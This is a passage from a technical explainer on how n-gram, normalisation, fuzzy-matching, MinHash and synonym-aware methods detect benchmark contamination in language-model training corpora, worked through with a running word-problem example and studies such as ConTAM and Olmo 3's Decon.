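These results might suggest using short n-grams and accepting any match, but short phrases also occur in unrelated text. To choose between rules, one would ideally compare their verdicts with a list of the true copies. Singh and colleagues had no such list, so they used the models' scores instead. They assumed that a good rule picks out the items on which the model has an unfair advantage, and they measured that advantage as the estimated performance gain:

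gain = score on the full benchmark − score on the items that the rule calls clean

Suppose a model answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, but only 55% of the 700 that a rule calls clean. The gain is 5 points. Singh and colleagues then divide the gain by its standard error to see whether it could be noise:

z = gain / (σ/√N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. In the example, σ is 0.49, so the standard error is 1.9 points and z is about 2.7. If the rule had flagged 900 items for the same gain, N would be 100 and z would be about 1. Singh and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest z, which favours rules that produce a gain by flagging few items. They call the whole procedure ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method).

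They applied it to 13 benchmarks and seven models. Four were Meta's Llama 1 models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three were Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion, trained on the Pile. They compared four metrics, each of which gives an item a score between 0 and 1. The last two columns show the scores of two baker copies for n = 8, treating each word as one token:

| Metric | What the score measures | Past tense | Number-swapped |
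|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram match | share of the item's n-grams that occur in the corpus | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Token match | share of its tokens that lie inside any matching n-gram | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Token extend | the same share, after extending each match as far as it goes | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Longest match | share of its tokens that lie inside the longest single match | 0.29 | 0.32 |

N-gram match comes from PaLM, token match from the GPT-3 report, and token extend from the Llama 2 report. Llama 2's developers also allowed a match to contain up to four differing tokens. Longest match was new. The copy with synonyms and the paraphrase score 0 on all four metrics.

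Unlike the others, longest match doesn't add up matches from different places. Suppose three unrelated pages each contain a different eight-word phrase from the baker item. Token match adds up the phrases and gives a score of 24/28, or 0.86, as if most of the item were in the corpus. Longest match gives 8/28, or 0.29.

This difference mattered a great deal in the results. The table shows for how many of the seven models each metric found a statistically significant gain, using 8-grams and the best threshold for each case:

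| Metric | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP | MMLU | HellaSwag | All 13 benchmarks (91 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 37 |
| Token match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 36 |
| Token extend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 33 |
| Longest match | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 54 |

Longest match was the only metric that showed a gain from contamination on GSM8K, MATH or MBPP, where items share many phrases with unrelated text. Singh and colleagues cite "a mosaic with chips of" as an example of a meaningless match in a word problem.

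The other metrics did better than longest match on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage. Their average z was above 12, compared with 10.3 for longest match. On this benchmark, the model's answer was the continuation it gave the highest probability. Singh and colleagues suggest that scattered phrases from unrelated documents can make the right continuation more probable, but they doubt that such phrases should count as contamination.

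On three benchmarks, no metric showed a significant gain in model scores from contamination. The metrics flagged no items in one of them, a set of programming contest problems, and up to about half the items in the other two, the commonsense tests COPA and SIQA.

### Shorter n-grams, rare matches and low thresholds

Singh and colleagues tried n-grams of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On almost every benchmark, the longer n-grams missed items on which the models did better. For PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 67.9% of the items had at least one matching 8-gram in the Llama corpus, but only 33.8% had a matching 10-gram. Using n-gram match, the estimated gain of the largest Llama model never rose much above 4 points when n was 10 or more. The gain was higher with 8-grams, so the additional items they matched were not just false positives.

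The study tested no value below 8, so the results don't show whether 7 or 6 would have been better. It counted in tokens, and eight tokens are about six English words. The GPT-3 team counted in words, so its n-grams of 8 to 13 words were longer than n-grams of 8 to 13 tokens, and closer to the lengths at which Singh and colleagues found many misses.

They also tested minimum-count rules, which ignore an n-gram unless it occurs in the corpus at least 5, 10, 20 or 100 times. Raising the minimum above one either made no difference or excluded items on which the models had gained, even though one might expect a model to learn little from a single occurrence among more than a trillion tokens.

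For longest match on the Llama models, the best thresholds were only 0.08 to 0.09 for MMLU, 0.10 to 0.12 for GSM8K and 0.18 to 0.22 for MATH. On GSM8K, a single match covering about a tenth of the question is enough to flag it. One flagged question is about assembling 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles. Its longest match in the corpus was "cars and 73 motorcycles," preceded by 84 instead of 57. The match may come from a copy of the problem with a number changed, but the phrase is too short to establish that. The 33- and 65-billion-parameter models answered the question correctly, and the two smaller ones did not.

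Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold separately for each model and benchmark. The best threshold typically varied by about 0.1 between benchmarks, but only by about 0.02 between models on the same benchmark. It depends on the model because some models benefit from matches that don't help others. In about half the cases, larger models gained more from the same flagged items. On TriviaQA, HellaSwag, COPA and PIQA, the smaller Llama models gained more, probably because the larger ones already scored so well that they had little room to improve.

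With the best metric and threshold for each case, the estimated gains for the largest Llama model were 25 points on Big Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the Pythia models, which are smaller, they ranged from about 2 to 8 points. Developers had usually reported much smaller effects. In the reports that Singh and colleagues collected, the estimates range from −5.8 to 3.5 points for the largest PaLM model, and from 0.9 to 3.1 on HellaSwag and MMLU for Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model. A negative value means that the model did worse on the flagged items than on the rest. Singh and colleagues think the earlier rules flagged too many harmless items or missed too many contaminated ones.

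However, their own estimates may be too high because they chose the metric and threshold after seeing the scores, and the best of many noisy comparisons tends to look better than it is. They acknowledge that searching so many settings can produce results that only appear significant, which is one reason they also plot the gain at every threshold.

### What score gains cannot show

More basically, the estimated gain is a correlation. A model may do well on the flagged items because it saw copies of them, or because they are easy. A trivia question about a famous person probably shares more phrases with the web than one about an obscure person, and it is also easier to answer without having seen the question. Singh and colleagues concede that a metric that only picked out easy items would do well by their measure. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to retrain the model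 without the flagged text, which is expensive for large models.

The absence of a gain is also ambiguous. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, the most lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of the items for the Pythia models, but the models showed no gain. ConTAM treats these matches as false positives, but some may be real copies that the models were too weak to use. The method also can't detect a gain of any plausible size when a metric flags nearly all of a benchmark or almost none of it.

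For paraphrases, the main limitation of ConTAM is that it only compares n-gram metrics with each other. If they all miss a paraphrased test item, it stays in the "clean" group and raises the baseline score. Suppose a model can answer 50% of the questions in a 1,000-item benchmark without having seen them. The corpus contains verbatim copies of 200 items, on which the model scores 90%, and paraphrases of another 200, on which it scores 80%. Its overall score is 64%, so contamination has added 14 points. A metric that finds only the verbatim copies, and all of them, leaves 800 "clean" items, on which the model scores 57.5%. The estimated gain is then 6.5 points, less than half the true figure.

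## What do stemming and other text normalisation recover?

An n-gram search can miss a copy that differs from the test item only in tense, capitals or punctuation. Text normalisation removes some of these differences by rewriting both texts in a standard form before the program compares them. Here is the start of the baker item after each of the usual steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A baker prepares 24 rolls each morning. She delivers five to her neighbours |
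| Lower-casing | a baker prepares 24 rolls each morning. she delivers five to her neighbours |
| Removing punctuation | a baker prepares 24 rolls each morning she delivers five to her neighbours |
| Removing stop words | baker prepares 24 rolls morning delivers five neighbours |
| Stemming | baker prepar 24 roll morn deliv five neighbour |
| Or lemmatisation | baker prepare 24 roll morning deliver five neighbour |

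Unicode normalisation usually comes before all of these steps. Text from a PDF may store the "fi" of "five" as a single character, so the word doesn't match "five" typed as four letters. NFKC, a common form of this normalisation, replaces that character with two letters, and a non-breaking space with an ordinary one. Line breaks prevented matches in the search for 50-character strings, but they don't once the text is split into words.

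Developers disagree about even the simplest normalisation steps. The GPT-3 team lower-cased its text and removed punctuation. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which includes a 13-gram audit of four corpora, applied NFKC and removed punctuation but kept capitals because they carry information about proper nouns. Singh and colleagues compared four metrics, two of which, token extend and longest match, use no normalisation because they can allow for a few mismatched tokens. Longest match gave the best results overall, but it differs from the other metrics in several ways, so its success doesn't show that normalisation is useless.

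### Treating the corpus and the query alike

Normalisation works only if the corpus and the query go through the same steps. A stemmed query for the baker item contains "baker prepar 24 roll", which no ordinary web page contains, so a search of unstemmed text finds nothing. Even two versions of the same stemmer can produce different stems. Martin Porter's 1980 stemmer leaves "argument" unchanged. *The Porter Stemming Algorithm*, Porter's page about it, warns of a common programming error, trying shorter suffixes after the longest one has failed. A version with that error would cut the word to "argum", which wouldn't match the correct version's "argument".

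Nobody can search an existing *Infini-gram mini* index by stem, because it stores the corpus as raw bytes, in which "prepares" and "prepared" are different strings. An index of tokens has the same limitation. A program could query every combination of word forms, but the baker item's four verbs have four or five forms each, which makes 320 versions of one question. The alternative is to stem the whole corpus and build a second index. Developers who index the benchmark instead can easily rebuild their small table, but they still have to stem every document as they read the corpus.

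### Porter's suffix rules

Porter's stemmer has no dictionary. It removes or replaces suffixes in five steps, and most rules apply only if enough of the word would be left. Snowball's *The Porter stemming algorithm*, from the website of Porter's programming language for stemmers, gives the rules in full. They measure the length of a word or stem by writing it as

[C](VC)^m[V]

where C is a group of consonants, V is a group of vowels, and square brackets mark optional parts. The measure m counts the vowel-consonant pairs, so "tree" has m = 0, "trouble" has m = 1 and "private" has m = 2. The rules treat the verbs of the baker item and its past-tense copy as follows:

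| Word | Rules that apply | Stem |
|---|---|---|
| prepares | remove -s; remove -e, because "prepar" has m = 2 | prepar |
| prepared | remove -ed, because "prepar" contains a vowel | prepar |
| delivers | remove -s; remove -er, because "deliv" has m = 2 | deliv |
| delivered | remove -ed; remove -er | deliv |
| sells | remove -s | sell |
| sold | none | sold |
| does | remove -s | doe |
| did | none | did |

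Lemmatisation looks up the dictionary form of each word, so it can turn "sold" into "sell", which no suffix rule can do, and map "does" and "did" to "do". It takes more computation than stemming. *Topical Discovery of Web Content* (2015) explains that a lemmatiser usually needs a second program to label parts of speech, since "meeting" may be a noun or a form of "meet".

The table below shows the longest run of words that each altered copy shares with the original. The last column shows the effect of replacing each numeral with a placeholder, which Ceska and Fox tested in the experiment described below.

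| Copy | As written | Porter stems | Dictionary forms | Numerals replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 14 | 28 | 8 |
| Synonyms | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Number-swapped | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Paraphrase | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After Porter stemming, the first 14 words of the past-tense copy match, so two of the 16 13-grams do too, and a rule that requires only one matching 13-gram now flags the copy. Stemming is not enough for stricter rules such as PaLM's, which has a threshold of 70%, because only eight of the 21 8-grams (38%) match. Lemmatisation makes all 28 words match, so every n-gram rule flags the copy.

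Replacing the numerals similarly helps match the number-swapped copy. Only the words "five" and "six" still differ, and six of the 13-grams match.

None of these steps helps with the paraphrase. Porter's rules don't connect "baker" with "bakes", because they remove -er only if the rest of the word has more than one vowel-consonant sequence, and "bak" has only one. If they did connect the two, the texts would share one more word, but in a different place. The steps don't help with the natural paraphrase that Yang and colleagues found in MATH either, in which "multiples of 11" becomes "divisible by 11". The longest run the two questions share is "How many", with or without stemming. *K2-Horizon* warns that its own 8-gram filter will not find paraphrased or translated items, and a stemmer would seldom change that.

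### What normalisation damages

Stemming can merge unrelated words. Porter's rules cut both "universe" and "university" to "univers", and both "denominator" and "denomination" to "denomin". They also turned "herring" into "her" until Porter added an exception in a later version, according to Snowball's *The English (Porter2) stemming algorithm*. Stemming can also fail to merge related words. "Argue" becomes "argu" but "argument" doesn't change, and "divide" becomes "divid" while "divisible" becomes "divis".

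Removing stop words, the most common words in a language, loses more information. Most stop-word lists include "not", so "Which of these is a prime number?" and "Which of these is not a prime number?" both become "prime number". *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025), a study of people's narratives, kept stop words because they made up about half the text. In its example, Cinderella looking for a slipper hidden in the castle and looking at a slipper hidden by the castle both become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle".

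The order of stemming and stop-word removal also matters. *Natural Language Processing* (2026) notes that removing stop words before stemming can leave some of their inflected forms in the text. Removing them after stemming requires a stemmed stop-word list, because Porter's rules turn "this" into "thi".

Normalisation does the most damage to code and formulas, because small marks and short words carry much of their meaning. Without punctuation, "total + tax" and "total - tax" are the same. A typical English stop list removes "if", "not" and "in" from the Python condition "if x not in seen". NFKC turns x² into x2, and 2³ into 23. Even in prose, removing punctuation can create false matches. *A Survey on Information Retrieval, Text Categorization, and Web Crawling* (2012) mentions a search for a company called C.A.T. that returns pages about cats.

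Languages other than English need their own rules or dictionaries, and Snowball's website offers stemmers for several. Stemming is most needed in languages such as Czech, where a noun's ending depends on its role in the sentence, so a small edit can change many more words than in English.

### A current example

Nguyen and colleagues checked MixtureVitae, an open corpus, against a table of benchmark 13-grams. Their program applies NFKC Unicode normalisation, lower-cases the text, splits it into words and removes common English stop words, but it doesn't stem or lemmatise.

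Removing stop words makes each 13-gram cover more of the original text. Suppose the list contains "a", "and", "did", "does", "each", "for", "her", "how", "she", "the" and "to". The baker item then shrinks from 28 words to 15 and has three 13-grams instead of 16. The program flags a document only if at least three different 13-grams match, so changing any one of the 15 words would hide a copy. The past-tense copy shares a run of only six words with the original. Porter stemming would raise that to eight, which is still too short, although stemming without stop-word removal gave a run of 14. Lemmatisation would recover the copy in full.

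To flag a document, the program also requires the matches to make up at least 0.1% of the document's distinct 13-grams. A page with more than 3,000 distinct 13-grams could therefore quote the baker item verbatim without being flagged. That is roughly 5,600 words if the page has the same proportion of stop words as the item.

The tool for *Olmo 3* keeps every word, including "not", but gives each n-gram a weight that rises with its rarity among the benchmark items. The overlap score is the total weight of the n-grams that the two texts share, divided by the total weight of all n-grams in the test item. A match on a stock phrase therefore adds little to the score.

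### Evidence on stemming and lemmatisation

No published contamination study appears to have tested stemming or lemmatisation on its own. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) came closest to doing so in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*. They used Bing to search the web for questions from six benchmarks, then checked whether Common Crawl had indexed the pages they found. Exact matching missed too many copies, so they switched to METEOR, a machine translation metric that tolerates short insertions and changes in word form. They counted items scoring above 0.75 as contaminated, which flagged 29.1% of MMLU and 45.8% of C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions.

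The study doesn't separate the effect of word forms from that of the other changes. That effect may have been small, because METEOR compares individual words and doesn't need a long unbroken run of matches. The past-tense baker copy keeps 24 of its 28 words, or 86%, so it would probably pass the threshold without stemming.

The most relevant controlled experiment comes from plagiarism detection. Ceska and Fox (2009), in *The Influence of Text Pre-processing on Plagiarism Detection*, used 1,500 Czech texts about politics, of which students had made 550 by combining and editing news reports. The students copied several paragraphs, then deleted about a fifth of the sentences and a tenth of the words, moved other sentences and reworded a few. Ceska and Fox tested each step separately and measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

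F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Treatment | F1 with single words | F1 with 4-grams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.29% | 95.68% |
| Lemmatisation | 82.21% | 95.49% |
| Stop words removed | not stated | 93.89% |
| Numbers replaced | not stated | 95.84% |

Lemmatisation lowered accuracy by about four points with single words and by 0.2 points with 4-grams, even though Czech should give it many word forms to merge. Ceska and Fox suggest that the effect is smaller with 4-grams because neighbouring words already restrict which forms can occur. Removing stop words cut the running time by about a third but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, which suggests that common words help to identify copied passages.

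These results may understate the value of lemmatisation for benchmark items. The students copied whole paragraphs, so most of their texts probably kept many exact 4-grams. A benchmark question may be only a sentence or two, and a change of tense can break all its long n-grams. The paper also reports only F1 for these tests, so lemmatisation may have raised recall while lowering precision.

*From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of ways to represent the meaning of text, concludes from research on search engines that normalisation generally raises recall and lowers precision. It suggests normalising aggressively in a small collection, but perhaps not at all in a very large one, where precision may matter more. *How Does A Text Preprocessing Pipeline Affect Ontology Matching?* (2024) found a similar trade-off when pairing equivalent concepts from different databases. Basic steps such as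 lower-casing improved both measures, while stop-word removal and stemming or lemmatisation raised median recall slightly and lowered median precision. Lemmatisation lowered precision less than stemming did.

The advice about large collections may not carry over to contamination checks. A search engine may list a document because it shares a single word with the query, so confusing "universe" with "university" can bring in irrelevant pages. In a 13-gram check, the same confusion causes a false match only if the other 12 words also agree, in the same order. Stemming should therefore reduce precision less for long n-grams and increase recall more, since one changed ending is enough to prevent a match. The Czech results are consistent with the smaller loss of precision, but Ceska and Fox reported lemmatisation only for single words and 4-grams, so its effect at the lengths that developers use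 remains untested.

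## What does matching that tolerates edits and gaps recover?

Stemming and lemmatisation help only with differences that a rule or a dictionary covers. Fuzzy matching accepts any kind of difference, as long as there are few. A program can count the differences, extend an exact match past them, or measure how many n-grams two texts share.

### Counting edits

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A program works it out by filling in a table. The cell in row i and column j holds the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other:

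d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i − 1, j) + 1, d(i, j − 1) + 1 and d(i − 1, j − 1) + c

Here c is 0 if the two letters at i and j are the same, and 1 if they differ. This is the table for "sells" and "sold", which Porter's suffix rules could not match:

| | (start) | s | o | l | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| l | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
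| l | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| s | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The distance is in the bottom right corner. Three edits are enough: replacing e with o, replacing the second l with d, and deleting the final s.

Search engines such as Elasticsearch offer fuzzy queries that apply this test to each word separately, allowing up to two edits per word. They match "prepares" with "prepared" (one edit) and "delivers" with "delivered" (two), but not "sells" with "sold" or "does" with "did" (three each). On the past-tense baker copy, a fuzzy query therefore recovers the same two verbs as the Porter stemmer. It also catches misspellings and scanning errors, which no suffix rule covers. It does not catch rewording, because "rolls" and "buns" are four edits apart and "rest" and "remainder" are seven. It can also match words with different meanings, such as "maximum" and "minimum", which are only two edits apart.

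A program can also count edits in whole words over the entire question. For the 28-word baker item, the distances are:

| Copy | Words inserted, deleted or substituted |
|---|---|
| Past tense | 4 |
| Synonyms | 9 |
| Number-swapped | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 22 |

A search that allows up to ten edits would find three of the four copies, including the one with synonyms, which no 8-gram or 13-gram search can find. The paraphrase is almost as far from the original as a text that shares no words with it, partly because edit distance has no operation for moving a clause.

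This kind of matching is hard to run on a large corpus because it takes so much computation. To find the best match anywhere in the corpus, the program needs a table with a row for each word of the question and a column for each word of the corpus. A thousand questions of this length and a corpus of a trillion words would require 28 quadrillion cells. Tools for large corpora therefore use a fast exact lookup to decide which passages to examine.

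### Extending an exact match

Llama 2's developers used a method of this kind, which Singh and colleagues call token extend. It first finds a seed, an exact match of at least n tokens. It then compares the tokens on either side, one position at a time, and continues past mismatches up to a fixed limit, the skip budget. BLAST, a program for comparing DNA sequences, extends its matches in a similar way.

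With a seed of eight words and Llama 2's budget of four, again treating words as tokens, the baker copies give these results:

| Copy | Longest exact run | Mismatches passed | Words matched (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 words | 4 | 24 |
| Number-swapped | 9 words | 3 | 25 |
| Synonyms | 5 words | no seed | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 2 words | no seed | 0 |

The past-tense copy has a seed in "the rest for $3 each. How many dollars", and the match extends from it to the whole item with exactly four mismatches. This raises the share of matching words from 29% to 86%. At a threshold of 80%, one of those Llama 2's developers used, allowing these mismatches changes the item's label from clean to contaminated.

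The copy with synonyms has no seed, so the program never examines it, however large the budget. Any search that starts from an exact seed will miss copies without one, even if it tolerates edits afterwards. With a seed of five words, the program would find the copy through "How many dollars does she", and a budget of four would extend the match to 18 words, 14 of them identical. But the program would also have to examine every other page that contains that phrase.

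Short items often lack a seed even when the changes are within the budget. For example, three well-placed changes remove every 8-gram from the baker item. An item needs at least 40 words to guarantee that any copy with four substitutions keeps an 8-word seed. The past-tense copy keeps one because eight unchanged words happen to lie between "sold" and "did".

The budget also covers only substitutions. Suppose the past-tense copy read "and then sold the rest". The extra word shifts everything before it by one place relative to the original, so the program counts each of those words as a mismatch. The match would cover at most 12 of the item's words instead of 24. Edit distance would count the insertion as a single edit.

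Singh and colleagues tested budgets from zero to five tokens on their 13 benchmarks and found that the choice made little or no difference to the estimated performance gain. To see why, they ranked each benchmark's items by their token-extend scores with budgets of zero and five. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was between 0.978 and 0.997 on every benchmark, for both the Llama corpus and the Pile.

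The scores themselves did change. These are the increases, on the scale from 0 to 1, for some of the benchmarks in the Llama corpus:

| Benchmark | Average increase | Largest increase for one item |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.059 | 0.255 |
| MATH | 0.048 | 0.540 |
| GSM8K | 0.031 | 0.386 |
| MMLU | 0.031 | 0.463 |
| SIQA | 0.009 | 0.235 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the budget had so little effect because it doesn't allow insertions or deletions. The baker copies suggest another reason. The seed of the past-tense copy alone gives a score of 0.29, while the best thresholds for longest match on GSM8K were only 0.10 to 0.12. At such a low threshold, any item with a seed already counts as contaminated, and the budget doesn't help items without one. A few items could also have moved far up the list with little effect on the rank correlations, which cover a thousand items. The experiment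 therefore shows that the budget rarely matters for a benchmark's overall result, but it could still matter for individual copies under a strict threshold.

### The Olmo 3 pipeline

The tool for Olmo 3's midtraining data, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) calls Decon, also begins with an exact match, and the later steps run only if it finds one. As *Olmo 3* describes it, the tool works as follows:

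1. It looks up n-grams from the training document at regular intervals. A very common n-gram doesn't start a comparison. Instead, the tool moves forward one token at a time until it reaches a rarer match or a miss.
2. After a match, it lists every test item that contains the n-gram and checks the neighbouring n-grams in both directions. An item drops off the list after 11 misses.
3. It computes the overlap with each remaining question, weighted by the rarity of the n-grams. If the overlap is below a minimum, it stops there.
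4. It looks for the answer near the question, and for the accompanying passage if the item has one. Short answers have to match exactly, while long answers and passages need only share enough n-grams.
5. It combines the overlaps into one score. For an item with a question and an answer, the question counts for 75% and the answer for 25%. If there is also a passage, the weights are 70%, 20% and 10%. Ai2 removes the document if the score is above a threshold.

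The second step handles insertions and deletions better than a skip budget does. The tool checks only whether each n-gram occurs somewhere in the test item, so an extra word causes a few misses but doesn't misalign the rest of the text.

The separate scores for questions, answers and passages came from early failures. The first version handled DROP badly because its items are short questions about long passages. A question with fewer than 20 distinct n-grams now loses some of its weight:

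C = 0.5 + 0.5 × N/20

Here N is the number of distinct n-grams and C is the factor that multiplies the question's weight. With ten n-grams, C is 0.75, so the question's weight falls from 75% to about 56%, and the answer's weight rises by the same amount. For multiple-choice items, the tool compares the full text of the answer, not just its letter.

*Olmo 3* doesn't state the value of n, but its illustration uses runs of three tokens. If we count words instead of tokens, the baker item has 26 trigrams. The past-tense copy shares 14 of them (54%), the number-swapped copy 17 (65%), the copy with synonyms five (19%) and the paraphrase none. Shorter seeds let the search find more candidate copies, now including the one with synonyms. Each candidate must then pass the overlap test, though, and the copy with synonyms has very low overlap.

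That test is strict for short questions. The report says that they require stronger matches, and gives a factor that falls from 1 at 20 tokens to 0.8 at 50. As printed, the formula multiplies the overlap by this factor, which would make long questions harder to match instead. The factor would fit the stated aim if it were the required overlap, so that a question of up to 20 tokens had to match completely and one of 50 or more had to match 80%. On that reading, the baker item would need an overlap of about 95%, and all four copies would stay in the corpus. Weighting by rarity would change their overlaps, but probably not enough for any of them to be removed. A 100-word question could have more edits and still match. Six scattered substitutions would remove 18 of its 98 trigrams and leave 82%, just above the required 80%.

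Ai2's *Decon* is fast enough for large corpora. Its documentation reports a run over 30 gigabytes of web text, about 5.2 million documents. Building the index took 39 seconds, and checking the documents took another 176 seconds, or 34 microseconds per document. The tool flagged 1,851 documents, including 652 for SciQ, a set of science questions, and 278 for MMLU.

### Comparing whole documents

The third approach ignores the order of the matches and compares the sets of n-grams in two texts. Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams that the texts share divided by the number that occur in either:

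J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Developers mainly use it to remove near-duplicate web pages. For Olmo 3, Ai2 set the tool to look for pages with a similarity of at least 0.8, using 5-grams of tokens. This stage removed 24% of the 12.7 billion documents left after exact deduplication.

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too much computation, so developers estimate the similarity J with MinHash. A hash function turns each n-gram into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every n-gram in either document is equally likely to have the smallest number across both. The two documents' minima match only if the n-gram with that number is in both documents, which has probability J. The fraction of matches over many hash functions is therefore an estimate of J.

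To find similar documents without comparing every pair, the program divides the minima into bands and looks for documents that agree on a whole band. *Olmo 3* used 26 bands of 11 minima. The probability that two documents agree on at least one band is

1 − (1 − J^11)^26

This is about 90% for a similarity of 0.8, but only 1% for a similarity of 0.5. A second pass then checks the candidates' similarity more closely.

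A threshold of 0.8 is very strict for a text as short as a test item. The baker item has 24 5-grams. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them with new ones, which lowers the similarity to 19/29 (0.66). The number-swapped copy scores 10/38 (0.26), the past-tense copy 6/42 (0.14), the copy with synonyms 1/47 (0.02) and the paraphrase 0. The number-swapped copy has only about a one in 90,000 chance of even becoming a candidate.

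These figures assume that the copy stands alone. If a 1,000-word page quotes the baker item verbatim, 24 of the page's 996 5-grams come from the item. The similarity is 24/996, or 0.02, about the same as for the standalone copy with synonyms. To reach 0.8, the page could contain only six words besides the item. Jaccard similarity can find two copies of a web page, but it can't find a short question inside a long page.

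A measure called containment avoids this problem. It divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the test item, so the verbatim quotation scores 24/24 however long the page is. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a filter that uses a similar measure. The filter first looks for a shared 13-gram, ignoring common phrases such as the stock options of multiple-choice tests. It then counts shared 7-grams and divides by the number in the shorter text. The baker item has 22 7-grams. The past-tense copy shares two of them (9%), the number-swapped copy shares five (23%), and the other two share none. Changed words still lower the score, although the length of the page does not.

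A containment score depends on which text's n-grams are the denominator. *INFUSER* (2026), which describes a method for improving a model's reasoning, reports a check for overlap between its data and the 2.15 million samples of Olmo 3's instruction-tuning set. The data included 800 science questions, each joined with its options and answer. No pair reached 0.8 on either Jaccard similarity or containment. However, the paper describes the second measure as the containment of the training sample in the question, which would make the sample's n-grams the denominator. Each sample consists of a user's prompt and the reply. If a sample contained a 100-word question verbatim and a 400-word solution that shared no n-grams with it, only about a fifth of the sample's n-grams would be in the question, and the check could miss the match. The document filter used for *Infini-gram* also divides by the n-grams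 in the training document.

### Comparing code by its structure

Programs allow a form of tolerance that prose does not, because a parser can separate a program's structure from its wording. Consider these two functions:

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s += p
    return s

def add_up(items):
    result = 0
    for x in items:
        result += x
    return result
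```

The two functions differ in every name the programmer chose, so they share few long runs of text. But a parser turns both into the same syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together. Each function takes one parameter, sets a variable to a number, loops over the parameter, adds each element to the variable and returns the variable.

Riddell and colleagues used this kind of comparison in a 2024 study of contamination in MBPP and HumanEval, which Spiesberger and colleagues cite as earlier work on semantic duplicates. Riddell's group used Dolos, a program for detecting plagiarism in programming courses. Dolos writes each program's syntax tree as a sequence of labels such as "loop" and "assignment", and looks for runs of labels that two programs share. This is still an n-gram search, but it uses structural labels instead of words.

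This makes the search ignore changes to variable names, spacing and constants. It can therefore find the programming equivalent of a number-swapped copy, and many copies in which only the names differ. It is less useful when a program solves the same task in another way. For example, replacing the body of the first function with "return sum(prices)" changes most of the tree but not the result. Short programs can also have the same tree by coincidence, since many beginners' exercises consist of one loop and a return statement.

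Spiesberger and colleagues tried a related combination of tools on the MBPP duplicates they had found. The tools included MinHash, CodeBLEU (a score that compares n-grams, parts of the syntax tree and data flow), and a test for code that is identical apart from names and constants. Together, these tools caught only about one duplicate in 500. The researchers didn't run them on duplicates from CodeForces, a programming contest site, because those samples are mostly prose.

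One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into a single list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, takes elements off the end and reverses the result. A training example that Spiesberger and colleagues found uses a function that calls itself on each inner list. The two programs do the same job, but their syntax trees have little in common.

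## What does matching that accepts synonyms recover?

Edit distance can match misspellings and changed endings, but not synonyms such as "rolls" and "buns". Matching synonyms requires information about word meanings, which can come from a synonym list or word vectors.

### Synonym lists

Search engines have long used synonym lists. In Elasticsearch, the user writes rules that either make terms interchangeable, such as "universe, cosmos", or replace terms in one direction, such as "i-pod, i pod => ipod". The engine can apply the rules when it indexes documents or when it processes a query. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, recommends applying them at query time for most uses, because the user can then change the list without reindexing the documents.

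A synonym list multiplies the number of phrases to search for. If each of n words has k options, counting the word itself, there are k^n possible phrases. For a ten-word phrase, three options per word give 59,049 phrases and five give 9,765,625.

An inverted index avoids most of this work because it stores the positions of each word separately. The engine can merge the positions of "rolls" and "buns" and treat them as one word. Synonyms with different numbers of words, such as "dns" and "domain name system" in a blog post from Elastic, are harder because they shift the positions of the words that follow. The engine represents the query as a graph with one path for each wording, then searches for each path as a separate phrase. Each additional synonym of this kind multiplies the number of paths, and the post warns of a "combinatoric explosion" in large graphs.

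Someone also has to write the list of synonyms. A general thesaurus gives alternatives for every sense of a word, so its entry for "roll" covers buns, lists of names and throws of dice. It probably wouldn't list "friends" for "neighbours", as in the baker copy with synonyms, and it wouldn't list 36 for 24.

### Word vectors instead of lists

Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *SoftMatcha*, replaced the list with word vectors. A word vector is an embedding of a single word, learned from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions of two vectors u and v are:

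cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 if the directions are the same and about 0 if the words have nothing to do with each other.

SoftMatcha compares the vector of each query word with the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary and keeps the words whose similarity is above a threshold. It then uses an inverted index to merge the positions of those words into one list per query word, and looks for places where positions from the lists follow one another in the order of the query. It compares vectors only within the vocabulary, not across the whole corpus. If each of the n query words has about k matches, it merges about k × n lists instead of searching for k^n phrases.

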